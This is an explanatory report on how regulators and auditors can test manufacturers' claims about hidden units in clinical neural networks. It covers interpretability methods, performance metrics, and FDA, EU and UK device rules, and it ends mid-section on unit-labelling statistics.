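# Reading the hidden units of clinical neural networks as evidence for regulators

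## Hidden units, clinical models and the people who audit them

A clinical neural network is a program that turns data about a patient, such as an X-ray, a list of diagnosis codes or a nurse's note, into a score or a piece of text. Its behaviour comes from numbers set during training, not from rules written by hand, and it can be accurate even when nobody can explain how it works. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to provide that explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. As the field's methods reach medicine, manufacturers and researchers have begun to state that a particular element inside a network represents a particular clinical finding. Such statements are hard to rely on because what the element does can change with the patient and with the rest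 of the network.

Suppose a manufacturer writes in the file for a chest X-ray product that unit 212 detects consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) and drives the pneumonia score. Before relying on that claim, a reviewer needs to know which images the manufacturer observed the unit on, and whether they included tumours and collapsed lungs, which can look similar. The reviewer also needs to know whether the unit stays inactive on clear lungs, how far switching it off lowers the score, and whether the drop is as large for a child as for an adult in intensive care. If forty other units carry the same information, unit 212 matters little. Finally, the reviewer needs to know which version of the product the manufacturer examined, because unit 212 may do something else after retraining.

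### Layers, units and directions

A network computes in layers. Each unit in a layer takes the numbers coming from the layer before, multiplies them by its own weights, adds a constant and passes the sum through a simple function σ:

a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weights w and the constant b stay fixed once training ends, while the activation a varies from patient to patient. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and their units are hidden units. A common choice of σ, called ReLU, keeps positive sums and sets negative ones to zero.

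Suppose a unit has weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and a constant of zero. For inputs of 1, 3 and 4, the sum is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, and the unit is active. If the second input rises to 6, the sum falls to −2 and the activation is zero, even though the input with the largest weight has not changed. A single unit's response to one input therefore depends on the other inputs, and a real network repeats this effect over many layers.

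A direction is a weighted combination of units treated as one quantity, such as 0.6 times unit 212 plus 0.3 times unit 40. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for anything in the network that yields one number per input, including directions. In an audit, it is safer to reserve "unit" for a single neuron or image channel, because a manufacturer can test a direction without testing any of the individual units in it.

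The form of a unit depends on the kind of clinical model. In an image classifier, a unit is usually a channel, a small filter that the network slides across the picture. The channel gives a value at each location, and analysts commonly reduce these values to one number by taking the average or the maximum. A model of coded health records estimates a risk, such as readmission, from a sequence of codes for a patient's diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory results. Its units respond to the recorded codes, which do not always match the patient's actual conditions.

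Language models that read clinical notes or patients' messages split text into tokens (words or parts of words), and each unit has a separate activation at every token. A claim that a unit "fires for chest pain" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the token and somebody has checked the unit on a note that reads "denies chest pain". Most of these models are transformers, in which, as Barez and colleagues explain, every layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. No operation in that stream singles out one position. An engineer could rotate the whole coordinate system and adjust the neighbouring weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. Position 212 of a residual stream is therefore an arbitrary coordinate, and a claim about it deserves more suspicion than a claim about a unit with its own σ.

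### Label, effect and reasoning

The sentence about unit 212 combines three claims. The label claim is that the unit responds to consolidation, and the effect claim is that the unit changes the pneumonia score. A reader will probably also infer a reasoning claim, that the model relies on consolidation as a clinician would. Any of these can be true while another is false, so each needs its own test.

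Oikarinen and colleagues define a label as a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation. One can test the label "consolidation", for example, by running the network on images with and without consolidation and comparing the activations. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) reports a neuron in the last layer of a mammography model, number 451, for which four of the five best-matching concepts mention implants and four of the five most strongly activating images contain one. For neuron 242, all five concepts contain the word "calcification". These are good reasons to look further at both neurons, but five images are few, and a list of top images doesn't show how either neuron affects the model's output.

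To measure a unit's effect on the score, an auditor has to change its activation while keeping the image the same, and see how the score moves. The unit's label does not establish this effect, because a network can represent a characteristic of the input without that representation ever influencing the output, as *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) points out. The closest to a direct comparison of labels and effects comes from language models with no clinical purpose. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) took explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL, and kept only the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 itself rated as well explained. When an explanation implied that its neuron would fire, the neuron fired 64% of the time, and the explanations anticipated half of the actual firings. When the researchers intervened on the neurons,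 they found no evidence that these carried the named concepts through to the output. Both models are now old, and better labelling would raise the first two figures. It would not by itself change the last result, because the interventions tested how the neurons affect the output rather than when they fire.

A unit may need two descriptions. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), which also studied language models outside medicine, compared descriptions based on the inputs that activate a feature most strongly with descriptions based on the feature's effect on the output. The input-based descriptions were typically better at predicting what triggers the feature but generally worse at capturing its effect. A manufacturer who names a unit from the images that activate it most strongly, and then writes that it "drives" a score, is using an input-based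 description to support a claim about the unit's effect.

Regulators would most like to have evidence for the reasoning claim, but it is the hardest claim to establish. Suppose a reviewer confirms that unit 212 responds to consolidation and that switching it off lowers the score. The model may still rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the outcome in the training data without reflecting the patient's condition. For example, hospitals often X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, so portable images contain more pneumonia, and the model may have learned to raise the score for any image that looks portable. Barez and colleagues point out that an analysis can find a real causal pathway and still miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. To test reasoning, the reviewer needs cases in which consolidation and its usual companions do not occur together, here portable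 images of clear lungs and standing images of consolidated ones, and a prior view of what a competent clinician would conclude from each, to compare with the model's behaviour. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) presents a tool that searches and describes a network's units with this comparison in mind, and uses it to find flaws in medical models.

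### Why units and findings do not pair off

Units in a trained network generally do not match clinical findings one to one, which makes them harder to interpret. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes clear examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. One neuron fired for both lipstick and wild boars, so a person shown only the lipstick would have confidently mislabeled it. Another responded to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks, and a third to hedge mazes and toy terriers.

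The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has units, so concepts must share units. In a toy example with two units, A and B, consolidation activates A alone, a rib fracture activates B alone, and a pacemaker activates both. Activity in A can then mean consolidation or a pacemaker, depending on whether B is also active. But an X-ray that shows both consolidation and a rib fracture produces the same pattern as a pacemaker. If that combination is rare, confusing the two adds little to the training loss. The errors affect the few patients who have both conditions, and an average can easily hide such a small subgroup.

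Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis, and they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic units arose even though the network had enough units to give each feature its own. For an auditor, whether a unit is polysemantic matters more than why, and it can be measured. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* describes a method that converts the examples that characterise a unit into vectors representing their meaning, splits them into two clusters and scores how far the clusters diverge. A high score for unit 212 would be a reason to doubt any one-word label for it.

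Several neurons may also capture the same visual feature, which is why *NeurFlow* (2025), a method for image networks, analyses groups of neurons instead of single ones. If consolidation is spread over a group, unit 212 can stay inactive on an image even when the network has detected consolidation. Switching unit 212 off may then barely change the score, because the other units in the group still carry the information. Many researchers now look for directions instead of units, often using sparse autoencoders (second networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few proposed features). The difficulty partly remains because, as Barez and colleagues note, a direction that controls some behaviour may be only one of several structures through which the model represents the concept.

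### Measuring the output

The file contains claims about units alongside figures for the model's overall performance, and four measures appear often. In an example with ten X-rays, four show pneumonia, and the model scores them 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The six without pneumonia score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The manufacturer sets the alert threshold at 0.5.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here three of four, or 75%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here five of six, or 83%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises sensitivity to 100% but reduces specificity to 67%, because the patient at 0.4 becomes a second false alarm.

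AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all possible thresholds. *G4 & the balanced metric family* describes how to calculate it by plotting sensitivity against one minus specificity at each threshold, joining the points and taking the area underneath. More simply, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. The ten X-rays form 24 such pairs, and the model orders 21 correctly, so the AUROC is 0.875. A random classifier would get 0.5 and a perfect one 1.

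A confidence interval is a range that shows how far an estimate might be off because the sample was limited. If a model catches three of four pneumonias, its estimated sensitivity is 75%, but the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 95%, which is nearly useless. If it catches 300 of 400, the estimate is still 75% but the interval narrows to roughly 71% to 79%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* lists breast-screening studies whose intervals also vary in width. One AUROC of 0.853 has an interval from 0.801 to 0.905, while another of 0.930 has one from 0.920 to 0.930. The effect of switching off a unit is also an estimate, so it needs an interval too, especially when the manufacturer reports it for a small subgroup.

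### Who audits, and with what access

Before a product goes on sale, a regulator or a body acting under its rules examines it. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares five jurisdictions. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reviews devices itself, and by October 2024 it had authorised 1,016 that use AI, most of them in radiology. In the European Union, member states designate organisations, called notified bodies, to assess every class of device except the lowest. China's regulator approves the higher-risk classes itself and expects summaries of the source code along with performance reports. Japan and South Korea divide the task between a national agency and outside certifiers.

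Once the product is in use, a notified body returns for periodic audits. A hospital can compare the software's scores with what happened to its own patients, and independent researchers sometimes do the same across several hospitals.

These examiners have different kinds of access to a model. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three. With black-box access, the usual position of a hospital, an auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs. White-box access includes the weights and activations. Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, data and the developer's own test results. An auditor can have one kind without another; for example, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically leaves out the training data. The two papers differ somewhat in emphasis. *From Transparency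 to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the indispensable minimum because its results reflect how the system behaves in practice, whereas Casper and colleagues stress how much more scrutiny the other kinds allow. The second view has to prevail for claims about a hidden unit. Outputs can expose a shortcut and so undermine a claim about reasoning, but nobody can check the label or the effect of unit 212 without recording or altering activations.

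Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the part of the EU's AI Act that governs assessment by notified bodies, a reviewer can get access to the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. The reviewer starts with the technical documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the training, validation and test data. The reviewer may demand further evidence or tests, and must run tests directly if the manufacturer's are unsatisfactory. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies these provisions to products already under EU safety legislation, including medical devices. The rules for such products take effect on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices,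 expects bottlenecks before then because its members may first need a new designation under the Act.

So where the claim about unit 212 bears on conformity, a European reviewer who doubts it can have the manufacturer switch the unit off for a set of patients the reviewer has chosen and hand over the scores. This is more practical than examining the network directly, which reviewers seldom do first.

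## What regulators ask manufacturers to show

No American, European or British rule for medical devices requires a manufacturer to say what a hidden unit represents. Regulators ask what the software is for, how the manufacturer built and tested it, how well it works in different groups of patients, and what users need to know to operate it safely. Some texts also call for an explanation of the output but largely let the manufacturer choose its form. When a reviewer sees a statement such as "unit 212 detects consolidation", the manufacturer has therefore usually volunteered it. Once the statement is in the file or on the label, the general rules on evidence and misleading claims apply to it.

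### United States: the draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

The most detailed list comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025). The draft covers what to put in a marketing submission, the confidential file that a manufacturer sends to the agency before selling a device. In the guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, and a manufacturer may take another route that satisfies the law. The wording may still change. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists finalizing the draft among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

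The most common route to market is the 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA gives an invented example, a model that screens electrocardiograms for "Disease X". A table compares the model with the older product on intended use, inputs, outputs, the reference standard used in training, and performance, but not on how either one arrives at its answer.

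The model description is the part of the submission that comes closest to the network's interior. For each model, the manufacturer should set out the inputs and outputs, the architecture, the parameters, the loss function (the quantity that training minimises), the training method and how it chose any thresholds. The description should be detailed enough for a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model. However, two networks trained from the same description with different random starting weights can perform equally well even if unit 212 responds to different things in each, so a complete description does not necessarily show what any unit does. The manufacturer should also list the "features" and explain how it selected them, but here the word has its older machine-learning meaning of input variables, such as age or lactate, and does not refer to the features a sparse autoencoder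 extracts from hidden units.

The FDA says users can follow a simple decision tree, but a complete explanation of a deep network may not be feasible "even with comprehensive information on its inputs, nodes, and weights" (nodes are called units in this report). The agency concludes that users may struggle to verify a recommendation and so may misread or misuse it, especially if they have little training, must act urgently or are using a model with no evident biological mechanism. It recommends checking whether users can find, understand and apply the important information in realistic conditions, but does not propose a better account of the network's interior as a remedy.

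In its draft, the FDA says that explainability tools and visualizations can make a model more transparent and raise users' confidence in its output, but that badly designed or unvalidated ones could "significantly mislead users". It therefore recommends that manufacturers test them with the people who will use them. This recommendation would presumably apply if the chest X-ray product displayed the activation of unit 212 beside the image as a reason for the pneumonia score. The draft does not specify the test, and a study could find that radiologists understand the display without establishing that it gives a real reason for the score.

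The FDA also relies on testing behaviour to address shortcuts. It warns that a model can learn patterns peculiar to its training data, such as using demographic information because patients from one group happened to have the disease more often in that data. Such errors are hard to spot when people cannot interpret the variables the model relies on. The agency writes that an evaluation therefore depends on the quality, diversity and quantity of the test data. Test data should generally come from sites that did not supply the development data, and its draft suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Manufacturers should report results with confidence intervals and break them down by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, site and equipment.

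Breaking down test results by subgroup can catch many faults without an examination of the network's hidden units. If the chest X-ray model raises its score for any portable image, its specificity will be lower on portable images than on standing ones. A breakdown by machine type will show this, but a breakdown by hospital may not, because hospitals tend to X-ray their sickest patients in bed. The method finds only the differences that somebody thought to tabulate, which is one argument for examining the hidden units as well.

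The FDA wrote the draft's rules for clinical performance, but several would also suit claims about a unit. Under the draft, manufacturers should fix the study protocol and statistical analysis before they run the study, because post-hoc analysis can bias the result. An analyst does post-hoc analysis by searching thousands of units for one that matches "consolidation" and then reporting the match on the same images. For devices that resemble questionnaires and measure loosely defined patient characteristics, manufacturers may need evidence of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Labeling a unit raises the same question of whether its activation measures what the label names. Manufacturers should also report any difference between the version they tested and the version they release, and assess its effect on safety.

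### Decision support that never reaches the FDA

Some clinical software needs no FDA review. In 2016 Congress excluded certain decision support software from the legal definition of a device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued three weeks earlier. Software must meet four criteria to qualify. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the first rules out anything that processes or analyses a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic device, so the chest X-ray product cannot qualify, but a model that estimates readmission from coded records might.

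Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out the other three criteria. The software must display or analyse medical information, and it must support recommendations to a healthcare professional, which excludes tools for patients. Under the fourth criterion, the manufacturer must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis for the recommendations" and so not rely primarily on them.

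This is the closest thing in US device law to a requirement to explain, but manufacturers must meet it to avoid FDA review, not to pass it. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA's guidance recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the manufacturer developed and validated the algorithm. A manufacturer can supply all of this without examining any hidden units. The National Law Review reports that the FDA also now considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether the clinician can carry out an independent review.

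A manufacturer might offer an internal reading to meet the fourth criterion, but a clinician couldn't verify it. Suppose the screen shows that a feature labelled "raised troponin" contributed to a patient's risk score. The clinician can look up the troponin result and decide whether it matters, but she can't check that the label is right or that the feature moved the score, because both checks require access to the activations. Showing the troponin value itself, with the evidence linking it to the outcome, would give her something she can review. Because exempt software gets no premarket review, the hospital that buys it may be the only outside body to check whether the display meets the criterion.

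### Generative AI: a discussion paper and its critics

Generative models, which write text or produce images instead of returning a fixed score, fit these documents less well. On 18 August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on them, asking for public views on risk assessment, premarket evaluation and postmarket monitoring (FDA, 2026). Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) groups the discussion paper's 26 questions under risk, a "competency-based" approach to premarket evaluation, postmarket monitoring, master files for foundation models, and agentic AI. None of these headings concerns explanation or interpretability.

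The paper's risk framework has two axes. The first, as Innolitics describes it, is the software's role, which ranges from informing, to directing an action, to acting under supervision or alone. The second is how much harm a wrong output could do. Neither depends on whether anyone understands the model, so a fully explained system and an opaque one that do the same job would sit at the same point.

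Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Regulators would then rely even more on observed behaviour and have less reason to demand an explanation of the network's internal workings before sale.

The master files could matter more for hidden units than anything else in the paper. A master file is a confidential file that one company submits to the FDA so that another company can refer to it in its own submission. A manufacturer that builds a clinical product on another company's foundation model may have no access to the weights, so any evidence for a claim about a unit would have to come from the model's developer.

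The FDA received more than 500 comments on its framework for generative AI medical devices, with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation that represents both device makers and foundation model providers, supports the two-axis structure but wants the agency to refine it and use it to decide how much evidence a product needs. It also asks the FDA not to extend the word "device" to software outside the statutory definition. Taylor reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI in fiscal 2027. Until then, the January 2025 draft is the fullest account of what the agency expects from these products too.

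### European Union: two laws and a later start date

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation already applies to clinical software but has no provisions specific to AI. Under Annex I, software must perform repeatably and reliably for its intended purpose, and manufacturers must develop it according to the state of the art, with risk management, verification and validation. Manufacturers put the evidence in technical documentation, which the notified body examines. Under Annex II, this documentation must cover the software's design and development, its validation results, and the device's principles of operation and "mode of action", with scientific proof if necessary.

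Although that last item was not written with neural networks in mind, a reviewer can reasonably ask for proof if a manufacturer describes the mode of action as "unit 212 detects consolidation and drives the score". Article 7 of the Regulation also forbids labels, instructions and advertising that may mislead users or patients by attributing to a device functions or properties it does not have. A brochure claiming that the software recognises consolidation the way a radiologist does would risk breaching this rule if the model were responding to the look of a portable X-ray instead.

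The AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include medical software that a notified body must assess under the device rules. For medical devices, the 2026 amendment postponed these requirements by a year, to August 2028. Until then, a European reviewer who wants evidence about a network's interior has to rely on the Medical Device Regulation.

Under Article 11 and Annex IV of the Act, the manufacturer must give the reviewer a single file that includes the device documentation and describes the system's architecture, general logic, main design choices and assumptions, data, test results, what the system is designed to optimise for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". That phrase is the closest either law comes to requiring an account of a network's internals. Elsewhere the Act uses "learnable parameters" for the numbers that training sets. A clinical network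 has millions of these, and nobody could usefully state the relevance of any one of them alone. A manufacturer is more likely to describe the main inputs and design settings. A reviewer who wanted a unit-level analysis could cite the phrase, but it would be a weak basis for insisting on one.

Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the hospital, which the Act calls the deployer, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover accuracy, known risks and, when appropriate, performance in specific groups of people. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A product with no explanation function has nothing to describe under that item, but its users must still be able to interpret its output.

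Under Article 14, the manufacturer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, guard against over-relying on it, and override or stop it. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. A display of internal features could be one such tool, but a mislabelled feature would make it harder for the clinician to interpret the output correctly.

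The Act's right to an explanation, in Article 86, covers only people significantly affected by a decision that a deployer based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III. That list includes emergency patient triage and public authorities' assessments of eligibility for healthcare services. A chest X-ray product is normally high-risk because it is a regulated device, not because Annex III lists it, so its patients do not get this right. Patients who do have the right exercise it against the deployer. The deployer, such as a hospital, has to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, which it can do without knowing what any hidden unit represents.

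### The United Kingdom and the shared principles

British device law predates modern clinical AI, and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has been collecting advice on how its guidance should treat explanation. Its AI Airlock programme lets manufacturers and regulators work through these problems with real products. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports on an online workshop held on 18 March 2025 with participants from the health service, government, universities and industry. The agency says the report is not its formal policy.

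The report's most concrete content comes from BS/AAMI 34971, a 2023 standard that applies the usual risk-management process for medical devices to machine learning. According to the MHRA, the standard defines explainability as a system's ability to present the important factors behind a decision in a way that people can understand, with their weights if possible. The example is a model that shows how heavily it weights body mass index, cholesterol and blood pressure, which are all input variables. A reading of a hidden unit would fit the definition only if it named a factor that people understand (the label claim) and gave that factor's real influence on the decision (the effect claim).

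Under the standard, a manufacturer that cannot fully explain a system because it is opaque should justify this and put suitable mitigations in place. The standard also covers how different degrees of human involvement affect outcomes. In the United States, the FDA recommends that manufacturers consider AAMI CR34971, the American counterpart of the standard. A manufacturer that cannot explain its network therefore has an accepted way to say so and does not need to offer a barely tested unit label instead. A reviewer should prefer the candid justification to such a label.

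Workshop participants thought that regulators need global explanations, which describe the model's behaviour across all its predictions, while clinicians need local ones, which account for a single case. A claim about unit 212 is global in form but often rests on a handful of images. Participants also noted that SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for estimating how much each input contributed to a prediction, rely on models that themselves need explaining. The same objection applies to a sparse autoencoder, because it is a second network. Earlier MHRA work had found that explanation methods often add an interpretive layer without showing how the model itself works.

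The workshop's case study was OncoFlow, a system that suggests cancer treatments. One model extracts data from the patient's records and another matches the patient to treatments, using sources such as national guidelines and clinical trials. Its developers explain it with charts, a sequence of reasoning steps and a written "explainability statement". Participants found that such statements generally lacked detail about how users would interpret them, and suggested a template endorsed by the MHRA. They also wanted the steps to show which data the system had left out. None of these explanations or suggestions concerns hidden units. A clinician can use an account of OncoFlow's steps to see which guideline the system applied, and can check the account against the guideline itself.

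The FDA, the MHRA and Health Canada have also published joint, non-binding principles. Principle 7 of their good machine learning practice (2021) covers the combined performance of the clinician and the software, which the FDA says matters more than the model's performance alone when a person is involved in the decision. For an imaging aid, the main evidence is typically a reader study that compares clinicians' performance with and without the device. Principle 9 calls for clear, essential information suited to each user, including the scope and timing of updates and a way to raise concerns with the manufacturer. The agencies' transparency principles (2024) include the model's logic in what to communicate, but only when it is available.

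### Updates to an approved model

A claim about a hidden unit applies to one version of a network, and regulators increasingly let manufacturers change versions without a new review. In the United States, manufacturers can do this through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA finalized its guidance on these plans on 4 December 2024, according to Enzai's *FDA Issues Draft Lifecycle Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, the protocol for making and testing them, and their likely impact. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

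The manufacturer might, for example, retrain the chest X-ray model every year on new images and release it if sensitivity and specificity stay above agreed limits. The retrained model could meet those limits even if unit 212 had come to respond to pacemakers. The original file's statement about consolidation would then be false, although the manufacturer had broken no rule. A manufacturer that wants to keep relying on such a statement should add a retest of the unit to the plan.

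Auditors can at least find out which version of a device they are examining. The FDA notes that a new version or model generally needs a new unique device identifier, and recommends that study protocols describe how investigators will record the version used for each patient. In Europe, the AI Act does not require a new assessment when a system that continues to learn after release changes in ways the manufacturer determined in advance and described in the documentation for the first assessment. Such changes do not count as a substantial modification.

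### What the public files contain

Hospitals and independent researchers see much less than the regulator does. The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for most authorized devices, and in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) examined what these summaries reveal. They collected 1,105 summaries of AI devices published from 2021 to 2025 and searched them by computer for words such as "interpretable", "bias" and "traceability". Seven researchers then judged whether each passage contained real evidence on any of six principles from FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for trustworthy AI in healthcare: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. The team excluded 586 summaries for lack of relevant evidence and analysed the other 519.

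Only 18 of those 519 summaries, or 3.5%, contained evidence on explainability, and five used the word "explainability". The yearly share never rose above 5.5%, and in 2023 it was zero. Evidence on robustness was the most common, appearing in 57.6% of summaries, while evidence on traceability, which covers records of a model's origin and versions, appeared in 8.3%. Salih and colleagues found no evidence on any of the six principles in 128 summaries, or 24.7%, and no summary covered all six.

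The reported percentages make the summaries look better by leaving out 586 files that provided no relevant evidence. Including them, 714 of 1,105 files, or about 65%, have nothing on any principle, and the figure for explainability falls to 1.6%. The bar for explainability was also low. A heatmap or a highlighted region was enough, and the review's matching guide even lists confidence scores. Salih and colleagues found that most of the 18 devices offered generic visualizations of this kind, which point to parts of the input, and they describe no summary that gives the meaning of a hidden unit.

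The gaps also include information an auditor would need to test a model's behaviour. Salih and colleagues cite an earlier review of 692 FDA-cleared devices in which only 3.6% reported the racial or ethnic make-up of the validation data, and 81.6% gave no information on age. A hospital reading such a summary cannot tell whether the manufacturer tested the model on patients like its own.

A public summary may omit evidence that the manufacturer included in its confidential submission. Salih and colleagues saw only the public documents, and caution that missing evidence may reflect either poor reporting or a failure to meet the principle. The two documents probably differ, because the FDA recommends that the submission describe the architecture, parameters and training in detail, whereas the summary needs only the class of model, its limitations, the datasets, the statistical confidence of its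 predictions and any plans for updates. Manufacturers also leave trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of the summary, and an analysis of individual units could easily count as either.

But the missing pages are not evidence that such an analysis exists. Manufacturers are not required to examine their hidden units, so many submissions may contain no more about them than the summaries do. If a sales representative makes a claim about a unit, the hospital should ask the manufacturer whether the claim appears in the regulatory submission, which version of the product it applies to, and what test supports it.

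## Naming a unit and testing the name

Before calling unit 212 a consolidation detector, an analyst has to find out which images activate it. The analyst chooses a set of images for this purpose, called a probing set. The analyst then runs the network on each image and sorts the images by the unit's activation. A radiologist, or a language model that accepts images, looks at the top 10 or 20 and writes down what they have in common.

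An analyst who has a list of candidate labels can use a program to choose one. Some programs use a second network that scores how well a word fits an image. Others compare the places where the unit is active with regions that people have outlined.

### Network Dissection

The best-known method based on outlined regions comes from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. They assembled photographs with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit k, they find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in the whole set. They then enlarge the unit's coarse activation map to the size of the photograph and keep the area above that level, M(x). If L(x) is the area that people marked as concept c in image x, the score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

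IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The numerator counts the pixels that both areas share, and the denominator counts the pixels that belong to either. A score of 1 means the areas are identical. Bau and colleagues treat a unit as a detector if its IoU exceeds 0.04, and give it the label with the highest score.

The 0.04 threshold is lenient, since two areas of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their pixels. Bau and colleagues wanted to compare whole networks, and found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This is a good reason to use 0.04 for a comparison, but it doesn't show that a unit scoring 0.05 deserves its name. The method also depends on the list of concepts. If nobody has outlined pacemaker leads in the probing set, no unit can get the label "pacemaker lead", however well the label would fit.

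To check the labels, the researchers showed people 15 strongly activating images per unit and asked whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches. They included only units that people had already been able to interpret. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. Raters saw only strongly activating images, so the test didn't measure how the units behave on other images.

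### Mammograms and chest X-rays

In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018) asked two breast radiologists and a medical physicist to describe units from four networks trained to find cancer. They compared 134 annotated units with BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for reporting mammograms. Many units seemed to match a single known finding, such as a mass with a spiky edge. Others had no clear connection with breast cancer, or responded to both masses and calcifications.

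The follow-up, *DeepMiner* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), concentrated on units that seemed to matter to the output, because the last convolutional layer of its network had 2,048 units, too many to annotate. It defined a unit's influence on a decision as the unit's maximum activation on the image multiplied by its weight for the chosen class, and selected the 20 most frequently influential units for each of the normal, benign and malignant classes. A radiologist and a medical physicist looked at dozens of top-scoring patches for each of these 60 units. At least one of the two experts recognised a nameable medical phenomenon in 45 of the units.

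DeepMiner then used the names to explain individual predictions. In one case, the network classified a benign mass as malignant, and the most influential unit was labeled as detecting calcified blood vessels, a benign finding. Wu and colleagues think this helps explain the error. But it could equally mean that the unit also responds to something malignant-looking that did not appear among its top patches. Readers would need to see the unit's weaker activations to decide between these interpretations.

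Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues (2021) applied the automatic method to chest X-rays in *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models*. They used 14 concepts, with boxes or outlines drawn around findings, parts of the lung and medical apparatus, and kept the 0.04 threshold. A network trained with a loss function that gave extra weight to rare findings had 100 detectors, compared with 65 in a network trained without the weighting, but it classified no better. They also found detectors for conditions such as consolidation in networks whose training labels recorded only the severity of COVID-19, or only whether the patient was healthy.

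Their version of the IoU adds up the areas only over images that contain the concept. This matters for an audit because a consolidation unit's score falls if the unit is active outside the outlined region of a consolidated lung, but not if it is active on an X-ray with no consolidation. The original version, by Bau and colleagues, also includes images that lack the concept but carry another label of the same type.

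Neither clinical study measured how often a unit fires when its finding is absent. DeepMiner's experts saw no patches on which a unit was weak or inactive, so they also could not count how often it missed the finding. Neither team tested how well wrong labels would have done or whether switching units off changed the output. Both studies were early and exploratory, and their results are a reasonable source of hypotheses about what a unit responds to. A manufacturer who names a unit the same way today also has a hypothesis that still needs to be tested.

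### Why twenty good images are not enough

Suppose the manufacturer runs unit 212 on 10,000 X-rays, of which 500 show consolidation. The unit fires on 400 images, and 120 of these show consolidation. Precision, the share of images the unit fires on that show the finding, is 120/400, or 30%. Recall (sensitivity) is 120/500, or 24%. The overlap, measured in whole images instead of pixels, is 120 divided by the 780 images that show consolidation, make the unit fire, or both. This is about 15%.

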